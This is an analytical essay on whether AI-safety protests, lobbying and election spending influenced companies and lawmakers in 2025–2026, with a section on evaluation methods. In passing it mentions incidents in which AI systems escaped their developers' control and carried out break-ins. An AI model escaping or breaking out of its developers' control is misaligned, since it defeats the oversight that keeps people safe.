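Some campaigns have succeeded without the backing of a strong regulator or similar body. Google named its testers although no official could force it to, and the cage-free egg campaigns changed hundreds of companies' buying policies by threatening their brands. Those demands were easy to meet, and the targets had reputations to protect. Pressure from a journalist and 63 politicians over a voluntary promise may be enough to get a list of names from a company that sees itself as responsible, but there is no sign that it would have worked on xAI.

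Saline Township, by contrast, used its power but then gave way because the developer could afford a longer fight. PauseAI's appeal to the Dutch government may be another example. The Netherlands controls exports of ASML's most advanced chip-making machines, which gives it far more power over AI than any planning board, but it has shown no willingness to use that power to stop superintelligence.

Taken together, these cases support a narrower claim, that campaigners have done best when a company needed an official's consent and the official was prepared to withhold it. In those cases, even a delay hurt the company. To act against a model already on the market, an official has to open a case, find a breach and defend the decision in court, while the company goes on selling. Militant protest might persuade an official to open a case, but protesters can't carry out the steps that follow.

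## Legislators, voters and the industry's counter-campaign

No American or British official can refuse permission for a new AI model, because no legislature has created that power. ControlAI is briefing politicians to try to get it written into law. PauseAI agrees that politicians need briefing, but thinks they also need voters who will reward them for acting.

### Why a convinced legislator may do nothing

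PauseAI's leaders illustrate the role of public pressure with an imaginary member of the European Parliament. An expert briefs her on the risk of catastrophe, and she more or less believes it. Acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting for investment. Her constituents write to her about other things, so she goes back to those. PauseAI argues that the same briefing would have led her to act if her constituents had been writing to her about AI for six months.

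PauseAI UK takes the American sugar lobby as a model because people who made pumps and boxes for sugar producers once kept calling a legislator for five weeks. It wants 20 volunteers in every British constituency to ask their MP for a meeting and attend it together. That would take 13,000 people, more than the 10,000 the group hopes to recruit and far more than have joined any of its marches.

Transformer cites a survey in which 72% of the British public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. An MP can safely ignore that majority if few of those people would change their vote over the issue.

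Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York wrote AI safety bills before many voters cared about the subject, so the claim that legislators act only when constituents reward them is too strong. It better fits their colleagues, who have to decide whether to vote for such a bill when a rich industry opposes it.

### Political mediation

The sociologist Edwin Amenta developed a more careful version of this idea, the political mediation model, by studying the American pension movement of the 1930s. Francis Townsend, a California doctor, wanted the government to pay $200 a month to retired people over 60, provided they spent it within the month. Around two million people joined his clubs. Congress never adopted the plan, but pensions became more generous in some places than others. Amenta and his colleagues asked whether the movement explained the difference.

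They found that the effect of the same pressure depended on who held office and how favourable the conditions were. Where politicians already sympathised, a movement could get results by showing that it had members, through letters, petitions and rallies. Where they were hostile or indifferent, it had to threaten something they valued, above all their seats. Large gains required several favourable conditions at once. In a 2005 study, Amenta, Neal Caren and Sheera Joy Olasky tested this on state pension payments and a 1939 Senate vote, accounting separately for public opinion.

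The assertive tactic in this model is to endorse or punish candidates. Blocking Anthropic's door differs because it doesn't threaten any legislator's seat.

The model also makes it hard to isolate a movement's contribution. If sympathetic politicians hold office and the public agrees with them, they might pass the law without any movement. A good test would compare similar states that had equally sympathetic politicians but different amounts of protest. American states are now writing enough AI bills to make this comparison possible, but nobody seems to have done it.

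### The case for leaving it to experts

The opposing view is that expert lobbying produces AI laws and protest is mostly a distraction. Transformer lists some results of such lobbying: Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British government's testing institute, and parts of the European Union's AI Act, none of which needed a mass movement.

Unlike a crowd, experts can also write a workable rule. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" with a poor understanding of the problem. His example was the argument over data centres' water use. A legislator who hears about water from one group and extinction from another may conclude that the campaigners don't know what they want.

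But the experts' victories were fragile. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its act. No large group of voters was likely to punish politicians for either decision. Lobbying may get a rule adopted when officials are friendly but fail to protect it when those officials change.

### Four American decisions

Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and face legal action if they caused a catastrophe. Three advocacy organisations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action. More than 100 employees of AI companies and many Hollywood actors signed letters supporting it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz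 opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, an influential California Democrat in Congress.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He did not mention any protest in his veto message. Stop AI did not call its sit-in at OpenAI's entrance until three weeks later.

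A year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53. The sponsor, the governor and some of the supporting organisations were the same, so they don't explain the change in outcome. SB 53 required much less than the vetoed bill, dropping the liability and shutdown provisions and keeping mainly transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also followed the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had appointed, which made it awkward for him to refuse.

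Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while Guido Reichstadter was on hunger strike outside its office. The company had already called for similar transparency rules in July, and Reichstadter wanted it to stop developing frontier AI. The strike therefore explains neither the timing nor the content of the endorsement.

In New York, Bores and the state senator Andrew Gounardes got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. That version banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after negotiating changes that removed this ban, cut the fines and brought the text much closer to SB 53. The public record of the bill is about legislators, industry lobbyists and policy groups, with no visible role for blockades or hunger strikes.

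The fourth decision was in Washington, where the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Republicans had put into Trump's budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed on a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz but abandoned it because she thought it left children and musicians unprotected. State attorneys general, Republican governors, child-safety groups and populist conservatives had all attacked the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once he had lost.

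This vote is the best evidence that legislators follow their constituents, but the constituents who mattered were parents, musicians and state officials. Any AI safety volunteers who also called their senators were doing ordinary lobbying.

The record shows no role for confrontational protest in any of the four decisions. As with the companies, protest may have made the subject more familiar without this being documented. But the fact that protests came before SB 53 and RAISE is not enough to show that they contributed to either.

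### Westminster and Brussels

ControlAI began in Britain by writing to politicians it had never met and offering to explain the risk. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is more than most protest groups have achieved, and ControlAI did it without blocking or publicly accusing anyone. But signing a statement is easier than voting for a law, particularly against the wishes of one's party.

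PauseAI UK did similar work that month. By its own account, it proposed a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Several MPs who had signed its letter to Google DeepMind took part in the debate, so the confrontational letter may have helped the group find allies for a conventional campaign.

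A Westminster Hall debate lets MPs question a minister on the record, but it can't make or change a law. PauseAI UK's later proposals fall far short of a global pause, but they would do more than a debate if Parliament adopted them. The group has drafted amendments to a cybersecurity bill, including one that would require reports to the AI Security Institute when an attacker uses AI in a new way. It also wants a law making developers liable for harm, which it considers the most useful measure Britain could realistically pass soon.

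Speakers at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026 included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who negotiated the AI Act. Benifei argued that the code of practice under the act could extend to models a company uses only internally. That would cover the systems companies use to automate their own research, and it would not require a new treaty. But his remarks didn't commit anyone to this change, and Saskia Bricmont's request at the conference for more public support suggests that she didn't yet feel pressure from voters.

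In both cities, the outside groups used insider tactics, supplying memos, speeches and amendments as any trade association would. At most, their protests may have given them a reputation or a membership to mention in meetings.

### The super PACs

The industry began preparing for elections soon after the Senate vote. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American campaign funds that can raise and spend unlimited money but can't give it to candidates), started in August 2025. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's fund, which spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to help friendly candidates and punish critics.

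Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework instead of different state laws. It doesn't oppose every federal rule. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the group backed Representative Jay Obernolte in his primary. Obernolte later co-wrote a bill that would let the government suspend dangerous AI development.

Supporters of stricter oversight also have AI money. One such group, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The fight over AI law is therefore partly between frontier developers, and protesters fund neither network. A winning candidate backed by Anthropic may support audits but still oppose a pause.

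### Subpoenas to critics

OpenAI also used the courts, subpoenaing at least seven nonprofits in 2025 while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode. The company demanded his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI subpoenaed his group's communications with journalists and congressional offices about the company's restructuring.

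OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. That was a fair question to ask Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a California transparency bill. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

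A small organisation that receives a subpoena has to spend time responding and pay legal fees even if it has nothing to hide, and others may become reluctant to talk to it. OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed groups that wrote briefs, complaints and bills, but the known recipients include neither PauseAI nor Stop AI.

### The White House

The president's opposition has been the most consistent obstacle. In December 2025, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes later moves, including a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal policy overrides some state laws. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

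A hostile White House can stop a state bill that local politicians like, as happened in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed an AI bill requiring public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and a House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's leader that it was "an unfixable bill", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, after the bill had died, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so his voters evidently didn't mind it.

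Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown in September and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A week later he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in. He wanted official documents to replace the word "artificial" with "super". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests he didn't know that "superintelligence" had a technical meaning.

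### The 2026 elections

Leading the Future claimed early primary victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, where it had spent more than $1 million to help the Democrat Melissa Bean, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

The network's best-known success was against Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in June. The network spent $8 million against him. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, so the side with less AI money won. Other legislators may still have taken his defeat as a warning against writing AI laws.

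The November results look impressive for both networks:

| Network | Position | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
| Public First | Stricter oversight | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

The success rates, 85% and 59%, are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It did badly in riskier races. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, Senator Darline Graham lost despite $4.8 million from two allied committees, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First also had mixed results. Its winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's original AI act, but several Republicans it supported lost.

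A winning candidate may also take positions that donors oppose. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

The Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) overstates AI's influence when it takes this as a sign that AI played a "seminal role". Voters asked about AI can easily agree that it mattered, and HR NEWS noted just before the election that polls didn't show AI ranking high among the issues that decided people's votes. Many Democrats would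 also have won in such a good year without mentioning AI.

Votes on data centres are better evidence, because people were deciding on that subject alone. More than 40 local measures to restrict them passed. William Lawrence, a new member of Congress from Michigan, campaigned mainly against a local data centre and also called for a pause on AI development. His victory is encouraging for PauseAI, but it doesn't show which position attracted voters.

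### "Freeze AI Now"

On 20 October, two weeks before the election, activists held walkouts and rallies in 50 American cities and campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. They wanted a halt to AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules for it.

The organiser was Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had founded in August. Local demands varied a lot, which is roughly the confusion that Nguyen expected. Protesters in Denver gathered outside the Public Utilities Commission and asked for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. In Boston, the president of a teachers' union asked for "schools, not screens".

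Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile account, objected that the movement was less spontaneous than it looked. Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week, didn't name its donors, and shared a strategist with the Center for AI Safety. Unions and political parties normally pay organisers too, and this doesn't make the protesters insincere. The complaint about secret funding is fairer, particularly against a group that attacks the influence of money.

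No bill is known to have resulted from the walkouts. The one closest to their demand already existed. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The bill would:

- ban superintelligence permanently
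- pause the training of systems above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had safety rules in place
- require federal approval before the release of advanced models
- punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

The bill's pause resembles PauseAI's plan, and both use a threshold of 10^25 operations. But the European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify its riskiest general-purpose models, so the match doesn't prove that the drafters borrowed from campaigners. Sanders's office attributed the bill instead to the summer's incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports.

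Incidents probably explain the timing of the more modest AI Kill Switch Act as well. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would require developers to be able to shut down their most advanced systems.

Congress did more on AI safety after the election. A cross-party group of House members formed an AI safety caucus. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte, to let stricter state laws stand and to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. She published a summary of the changes on 19 November, the day Ban RSI rallied outside Anthropic, so the rally can't have influenced it. Sanders and Casar had already proposed a bill in September to ban recursive self-improvement. On 30 November, Dario Amodei outlined legislation that included a wait of 60 to 90 days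 before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Casar replied that a ban was necessary, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to bring his bill back in January. Even if every Democrat voted for it, the bill would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* seems to allow for this, since it aims for a federal law under a new president in 2029 and binding rules by January 2030. People who expect dangerous systems much sooner will find that timetable hard to accept.

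### Whether opposition shows that a campaign is working

The $54 million spent against the movement could be a sign that it matters, but an industry may also spend early to stop a threat from appearing. Leading the Future's founders had just seen Fairshake's methods succeed, and they would have had reason to copy them even if nobody had protested outside OpenAI.

The industry's choice of opponents is more informative than the amount it spends. Leading the Future spent the most against a legislator who had written an AI law, and OpenAI sent its subpoenas to nonprofits that had challenged its restructuring or worked on SB 53. When Stop AI blocked a door, the usual response was to call the police. This suggests that the industry fears laws and the people who draft them more than it fears blockades, though it could be wrong about which is the greater threat.

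Opposition can also succeed. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who thinks the super PAC wanted to intimidate legislators into leaving AI safety alone. If that worked on some of them, they may have decided not to introduce bills, which we couldn't see from election results. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one, because a bill can fail in either chamber or the president can veto it.

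A retreat by the opponents is a better sign. The two super PAC networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised by HR NEWS. The figures fit two explanations. The Intercept thought Leading the Future had pulled back when it saw how unpopular AI was, while the network said it had always considered primaries the more effective place to spend.

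Brockman's retreat is easier to explain. In September, he withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. NDTV Profit attributes this to "massive pushback" from OpenAI's employees after the campaign against Bores. On 10 August, students from the Sunrise Movement, QuitGPT and a socialist youth group had occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington lobbying office, carrying signs such as "OpenAI Bought My Senator". Police arrested 13 of them, according to Common Dreams' *Stop Stealing Our Future* (2026). The sit-in may have added to the employees' discomfort, but they had known about the Bores race since June, and Brockman had to work with them every day.

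## How the campaigns are evaluated

It is hard to tell whether a campaign has worked, partly because the reasons for most of the decisions that AI campaigners try to influence are private. For example, only Greg Brockman and perhaps a few colleagues know exactly why he withdrew his $25 million.

There are also very few cases, because the world has perhaps half a dozen frontier developers. In the second half of 2026 they faced protests, break-ins by their own models, an election and a series of new bills, so almost any change in their conduct has several possible causes. Some effects would take years to appear. A student who reads about a hunger strike in 2026 might turn down a job at Anthropic in 2029 without telling anyone why. Most published accounts of what the campaigns achieved come from the campaigners, who need donations and volunteers.

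These problems are older than AI. The political scientist Steven Teles and the former foundation official Mark Schmitt described them in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, which the Stanford Social Innovation Review published in 2011. They compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a law to limit carbon emissions. Both had plenty of money, many allied organisations, some business support and years of preparation. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought that the difference might have been mostly luck, although anyone judging by results would say that the health campaigners had the better strategy.

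Tactics also lose their effect over time. Flooding Congress with phone calls once showed that an issue had mass support, but it became nearly useless when every group did it. Teles and Schmitt therefore advised funders to judge organisations over many years instead of judging single acts of advocacy, and to look at how well the organisations adapt and whether informed people take them seriously. They compared a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who has to weigh unreliable sources and can't rely on a formula.

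Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King of the Walton Family Foundation disagreed in a later article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The foundation had evaluated scores of advocacy groups by agreeing measures with each one in advance. Each measure had to state who would achieve what, how much of it, by when, and how anyone could tell. Their main example was a report on teacher quality that the foundation had helped fund. The US education secretary cited it in a speech, which they counted as clear and objective evidence of impact.

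A politician citing a report is poor evidence of its influence, because politicians often cite reports that support something they already wanted to do. The foundation also counted press coverage and downloads, but Teles later called download counts "vanity metrics" in an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*. Holley and colleagues were still right to write down their expectations first, because a group that doesn't can call almost anything a success afterwards. Relying on trained judgement is particularly risky in AI safety, where many of the campaigners, donors and commentators know each other. Teles and Schmitt themselves warned that people judge their competitors too harshly and their friends too generously.

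### What each method can establish

A before-and-after survey, like the one around Just Stop Oil's motorway blockade, can show how much opinion changed but not why, because other events that week could also have changed it. Researchers can reduce this problem by interviewing people every day for a month and comparing those who answered just before the protest with those who answered just after. This leaves less time for something else to change people's minds.

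Comparing companies that campaigners targeted with companies they left alone separates a campaign's effect from changes across the whole industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the targeted companies published 40% of their safety reports on time before a campaign and 70% after it, while the others went from 40% to 60%. The targeted companies improved by 30 points, but 20 of those probably reflect industry-wide changes, leaving 10 that the campaign may explain.

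This comparison can be biased in two ways. Campaigners may target the companies that were most likely to give in anyway, which makes the campaign look more effective than it was. Companies that weren't targeted may also improve because they fear being next, as Baron's work on private politics suggests, which makes the campaign look less effective than it was.

Expert surveys measure informed opinion. In 2023 Social Change Lab helped survey 120 academics who study social movements. 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective for a cause that already had high public awareness and support, such as climate change. Only 30% thought so for a cause with high awareness but low support. The experts also thought the most important quality in a protest organisation was the ability to mobilise quickly after a dramatic event.

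The survey is useful because it asked many people who don't work for a campaign. But the experts had mostly read the same studies, so 120 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 120 independent findings. People who study protest for a living may also be inclined to think it matters. The question is also of limited use for judging campaigns about superintelligence, because in 2023 public awareness of the issue wasn't high and the level of support wasn't settled.

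The fourth method, process tracing, is the best suited to studying a single decision. The evaluator breaks a causal story into links and checks each one for evidence that rival explanations would not predict. Political scientists have used the method for decades. *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* describes a more recent practice of assigning explicit probabilities to the competing explanations.

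### A worked example

PauseAI UK gives its letter to Google DeepMind some credit for the UK AI Security Institute's early access to Gemini 3 Pro. To test claims of this kind, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group recommends asking what traces each step would have left. For this claim to be true, someone with influence over testing must have learned of the letter, Google must not already have settled on early access, and the letter must have tipped the decision. A forwarded email might show the first, and a dated agreement with the institute might show the second. If Google had firmly committed to early testing of Gemini 3 Pro before the letter came out on 29 August 2025, the claim would be wrong, even if all the other evidence fitted it.

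The probabilities below are all invented, but they show how much different kinds of evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% chance that the letter changed the decision, and then learns two things:

| Evidence (all probabilities invented) | Chance of seeing it if the letter changed the decision | Chance of seeing it if not | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
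| None yet | | | 20% |
| Google gives early access | 100% | 70% | about 26% |
| An internal message cites the letter as a reason | 30% | 1% | about 91% |

In 200 of 1,000 imaginary cases like this one, the letter leads Google to give early access when it otherwise wouldn't have. In the other 800, the letter makes no difference, but Google gives early access anyway in 560. That makes 760 cases with early access, and the letter is responsible for it in 200 of them, or 26%.

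The message appears in 60 of the 200 cases where the letter mattered and in about 6 of the 560 where it didn't. So the letter mattered in 60 of the roughly 66 cases with the message, or about 91%.

Early access barely changes the estimate because Google would probably have given it anyway. The message changes it a lot because it would almost never exist unless the letter mattered, though it would usually be missing even then. Evaluators say evidence has high certainty if it would probably appear when a campaign mattered, and high uniqueness if it would rarely appear otherwise. Campaigners tend to offer evidence with high certainty and low uniqueness, such as the fact that they got what they asked for.

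The result depends heavily on the 1% chance of finding such a message if the letter made no difference. That chance could be higher, because an employee who already wanted early access might cite the letter to win an argument or to justify a decision Google had already made. If it were 10%, the final estimate would be only 52%.

A thorough search of Google's records that found no message should also count as evidence. With the original numbers, it would lower the estimate from 26% back to about 20%. But no outsider has done such a search.

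Barbara Befani has helped develop this approach for evaluators. In *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (2017), she and Stedman-Bryce applied it to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. They argue that explicit criteria for collecting evidence make evaluators less likely to see only what they hoped to find. Befani and Mayne point out in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* that the method can make people more confident that a campaign had an effect but doesn't measure the effect. Even if there were a 91% chance that the letter won early access, that wouldn't show whether the testing made Gemini 3 Pro any safer.

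### PauseAI's account of its own results

Da Rui and Fournes argue that PauseAI has done a great deal with about $600,000 since 2023. They cite the marches and the conference in Brussels, and report that German members briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and persuaded 152 professors to sign a statement calling for limits on AI. French supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers in one campaign, and around 200 people a month apply to volunteer across the federation.

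This is a lot of activity for the money, but none of it is a promise by a developer or a new law. The closest thing to a result is Brando Benifei's suggestion that the European code of practice could move towards conditional limits on developing models above certain levels of capability. Da Rui and Fournes say the conference led him to suggest this, which would be fairly easy to check against his earlier speeches. If he had already proposed such limits, the conference gave him an audience for the idea but didn't lead him to it.

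The budget also understates the resources used, because it leaves out unpaid work. Fournes, who had spent about ten years in deep learning, worked full-time for PauseAI for two years without a salary. Paying him alone at the market rate for his experience could have added several hundred thousand dollars. Volunteers are a real strength, but they could have spent that time on something else.

The figure also excludes PauseAI US. One reader of the appeal objected that nobody could evaluate PauseAI without considering what the American group had done, and a staff member replied that the two are separate entities. That is a reasonable argument for counting their money and achievements separately, but it is less convincing for harms, because most people won't distinguish between two organisations called PauseAI.

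To their credit, da Rui and Fournes admit that PauseAI had no way of tracking how many people took part in its campaigns until it introduced an emailing tool in 2026. They also say that chapters had planned most of that year's visible successes before the group reorganised, so nobody can yet tell whether the new structure works better. Fournes is at least 80% confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a "large, aligned and effective movement" in under two years. He helpfully gives a probability and a deadline, but the prediction can't be proved wrong because he doesn't define "large" or "effective".

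Even a count of PauseAI's members could lead a politician to overestimate how many would vote on the risk of extinction. A volunteer who commented on *Existential AI Safety Needs an Effective Social Movement* estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI.

### The seven-month doubling

PauseAI UK prefers to measure its campaigns by attendance. In its review of the year, the group says that its protests have doubled in size about every seven months, and it imagines a march of one million people in Westminster. Attendance would have to double almost 12 times to grow from the 300 people who marched in February 2026 to a million. At the group's stated rate, that would happen around the end of 2032, well after many of its supporters expect superhuman AI.

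PauseAI UK isn't relying on steady growth alone. In its scenario, a serious AI accident frightens millions of people, and the group is ready with a date and a sign-up page. The size of the march would then depend mainly on the accident, and the doubling rate would be little help in predicting it.

The trend is also based on very few protests, and the group calls it "very" rough. PauseAI UK organised the February march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's present harms, and says the two groups turned out in equal numbers. About half the growth since the previous summer could therefore have come from Pull the Plug's supporters. If PauseAI UK's own turnout was about 150, reaching a million would take seven months longer.

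If attendance had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 730 by November 2026, when PauseAI UK marched again. Reports of "hundreds" are as consistent with 300 as with 730. A careful count from photographs would have been an easy test of the group's central claim about its growth.

### Harrison's estimates of past protests

Charlie Harrison, whose study of genetically modified (GM) food appeared earlier, also estimated how much protest had contributed to restraining several other technologies. Each figure is the probability of the outcome with protests minus its probability without them:

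| Outcome | Harrison's estimate of protest's contribution |
|---|---|
| Britain's tougher climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 percentage points |
| Harvard's cancelled solar geoengineering test (SCoPEx) | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear power phase-out | 10–30 |
| Domestic bans on ozone-destroying CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
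| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |

Harrison originally calculated the protests' contribution to an outcome by subtracting its probability without protests from 100%. A reader pointed out that this was a mistake, because an outcome that happened was not certain to happen, even with protests. If a ban had a 60% chance without protests and an 80% chance with them, the protests contributed 20 percentage points, but the original method would have given them 40. Harrison agreed and corrected his definition.

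The estimates are still guesses, as he more or less says. He spent two to four hours on most of the cases, and he had taken part in AI protests. For the geoengineering test, in which Harvard researchers wanted to study how reflective particles might cool the planet, he relied largely on timing. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people, published a letter against the test, and about a month later an advisory committee put the flight on hold. The timing is suggestive, but there may be a better explanation, as there was when a similar British experiment was cancelled. He gave protest only 10–30 points for that cancellation because some of the experiment's engineers had applied for a related patent, and the lead scientist blamed that conflict of interest.

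A more serious problem is that Harrison looked for technologies that people had restrained. Failed protests had little chance of getting onto his list, so it can't show how often protest fails. He could reply that he was answering Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who argues that societies have almost never managed to hold back a powerful technology. A few good counterexamples are enough to answer Suleyman, but a donor also needs to know how many campaigns failed for each one that succeeded.

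Another critic objected to the comparisons because none of those campaigns faced companies ready to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replied that AI companies weren't spending that much either, and that extending the life of Germany's nuclear plants had been worth about €73 billion in extra profit to energy companies. He was right that protesters have sometimes beaten rich industries. But AI companies have become far richer since he wrote, and two super PACs alone have spent more than $100 million on one election.

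The table also counts every restraint as a success. One reader who favours nuclear power and GM crops remarked that some of these protesters had been wrong, though he and Harrison agreed that a campaigner can learn tactics from a misguided movement. But counting successes this way can't show that funding protest does good, since a movement that closes nuclear plants may leave a country burning more coal. Harrison's companion study, *Go Mobilize*, sets aside the question of whether an AI pause would be desirable, so neither study can establish that a successful AI protest would make the world better.

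### Cost-effectiveness for donors

Donors have to compare protest with everything else they could fund. To do this, Michael Dickens, who reviewed the rainfall studies, built a rough model in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) that compares AI policy work in general with technical AI safety research.

The model assumes that a donation to research matters only if it pushes total spending past the amount needed to solve the problem, just as one vote matters only if the election would otherwise be tied. Dickens guessed that solving the problem would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion. He was very unsure of both numbers, so there was some chance that the true cost and the true spending were close enough for a donation to matter. Taking this into account, he estimated that policy work was about three times as cost-effective as research.

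Dickens called the model's inputs "made-up numbers", and small changes in them greatly change the result. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raise the ratio from 3 to more than 1,000. If researchers have close to an even chance of solving the problem without government help, research becomes the better choice. Dickens also admitted that he had decided to fund policy before he built the model, and that if the two had disagreed, he would first have tried changing the model. The model therefore explains his decision but provides little independent support for it.

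A year later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US. He had become more confident that peaceful protest works, but he called the protests' failure to gain traction so far "a weak negative update". This is sensible, because he hadn't expected visible results within a year, so their absence should change his mind only slightly. But if donors never expect visible results, the absence of results would never give them a reason to stop giving, so it would help to say in advance how many years without traction would be too many.

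Dickens's donation is weaker evidence for protest than it first appears, because protest may not be the main work it supports. He thought PauseAI US's letters to Congress might be its most important work, and he liked that its lobbyist focused plainly on extinction. He also said that, in the abstract, he preferred political advocacy to protest.

Costs are easier to estimate for elections, though still not easy, because votes are counted, whereas nobody has a price for moving a company one step closer to a pause. *Epistemic Spot Check* examines Eric Neyman's model of the value of donating to the congressional candidate Alex Bores. One of the model's seven inputs is the price of a vote. Neyman took $100 as typical, mostly from figures that experts mention casually, and tripled it for New York. At $300 a vote, the $600,000 that PauseAI has spent would have bought about 2,000 votes in a single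 primary. That doesn't make the election a better investment, and Bores lost.

### Harms that the appraisals leave out

The most common complaint about small AI protests is that they make a bad first impression. One critic of PauseAI worried that many people would first hear about extinction from "crazy fringe protestors" and dismiss the idea for good. A defender replied that every large protest movement starts with small protests, and that the critic had no evidence of a backlash. Another participant suggested wearing a PauseAI T-shirt, handing out leaflets in a busy street and recording how people react. This would be crude research, but it would take one afternoon and would be better evidence than either side's guesses.

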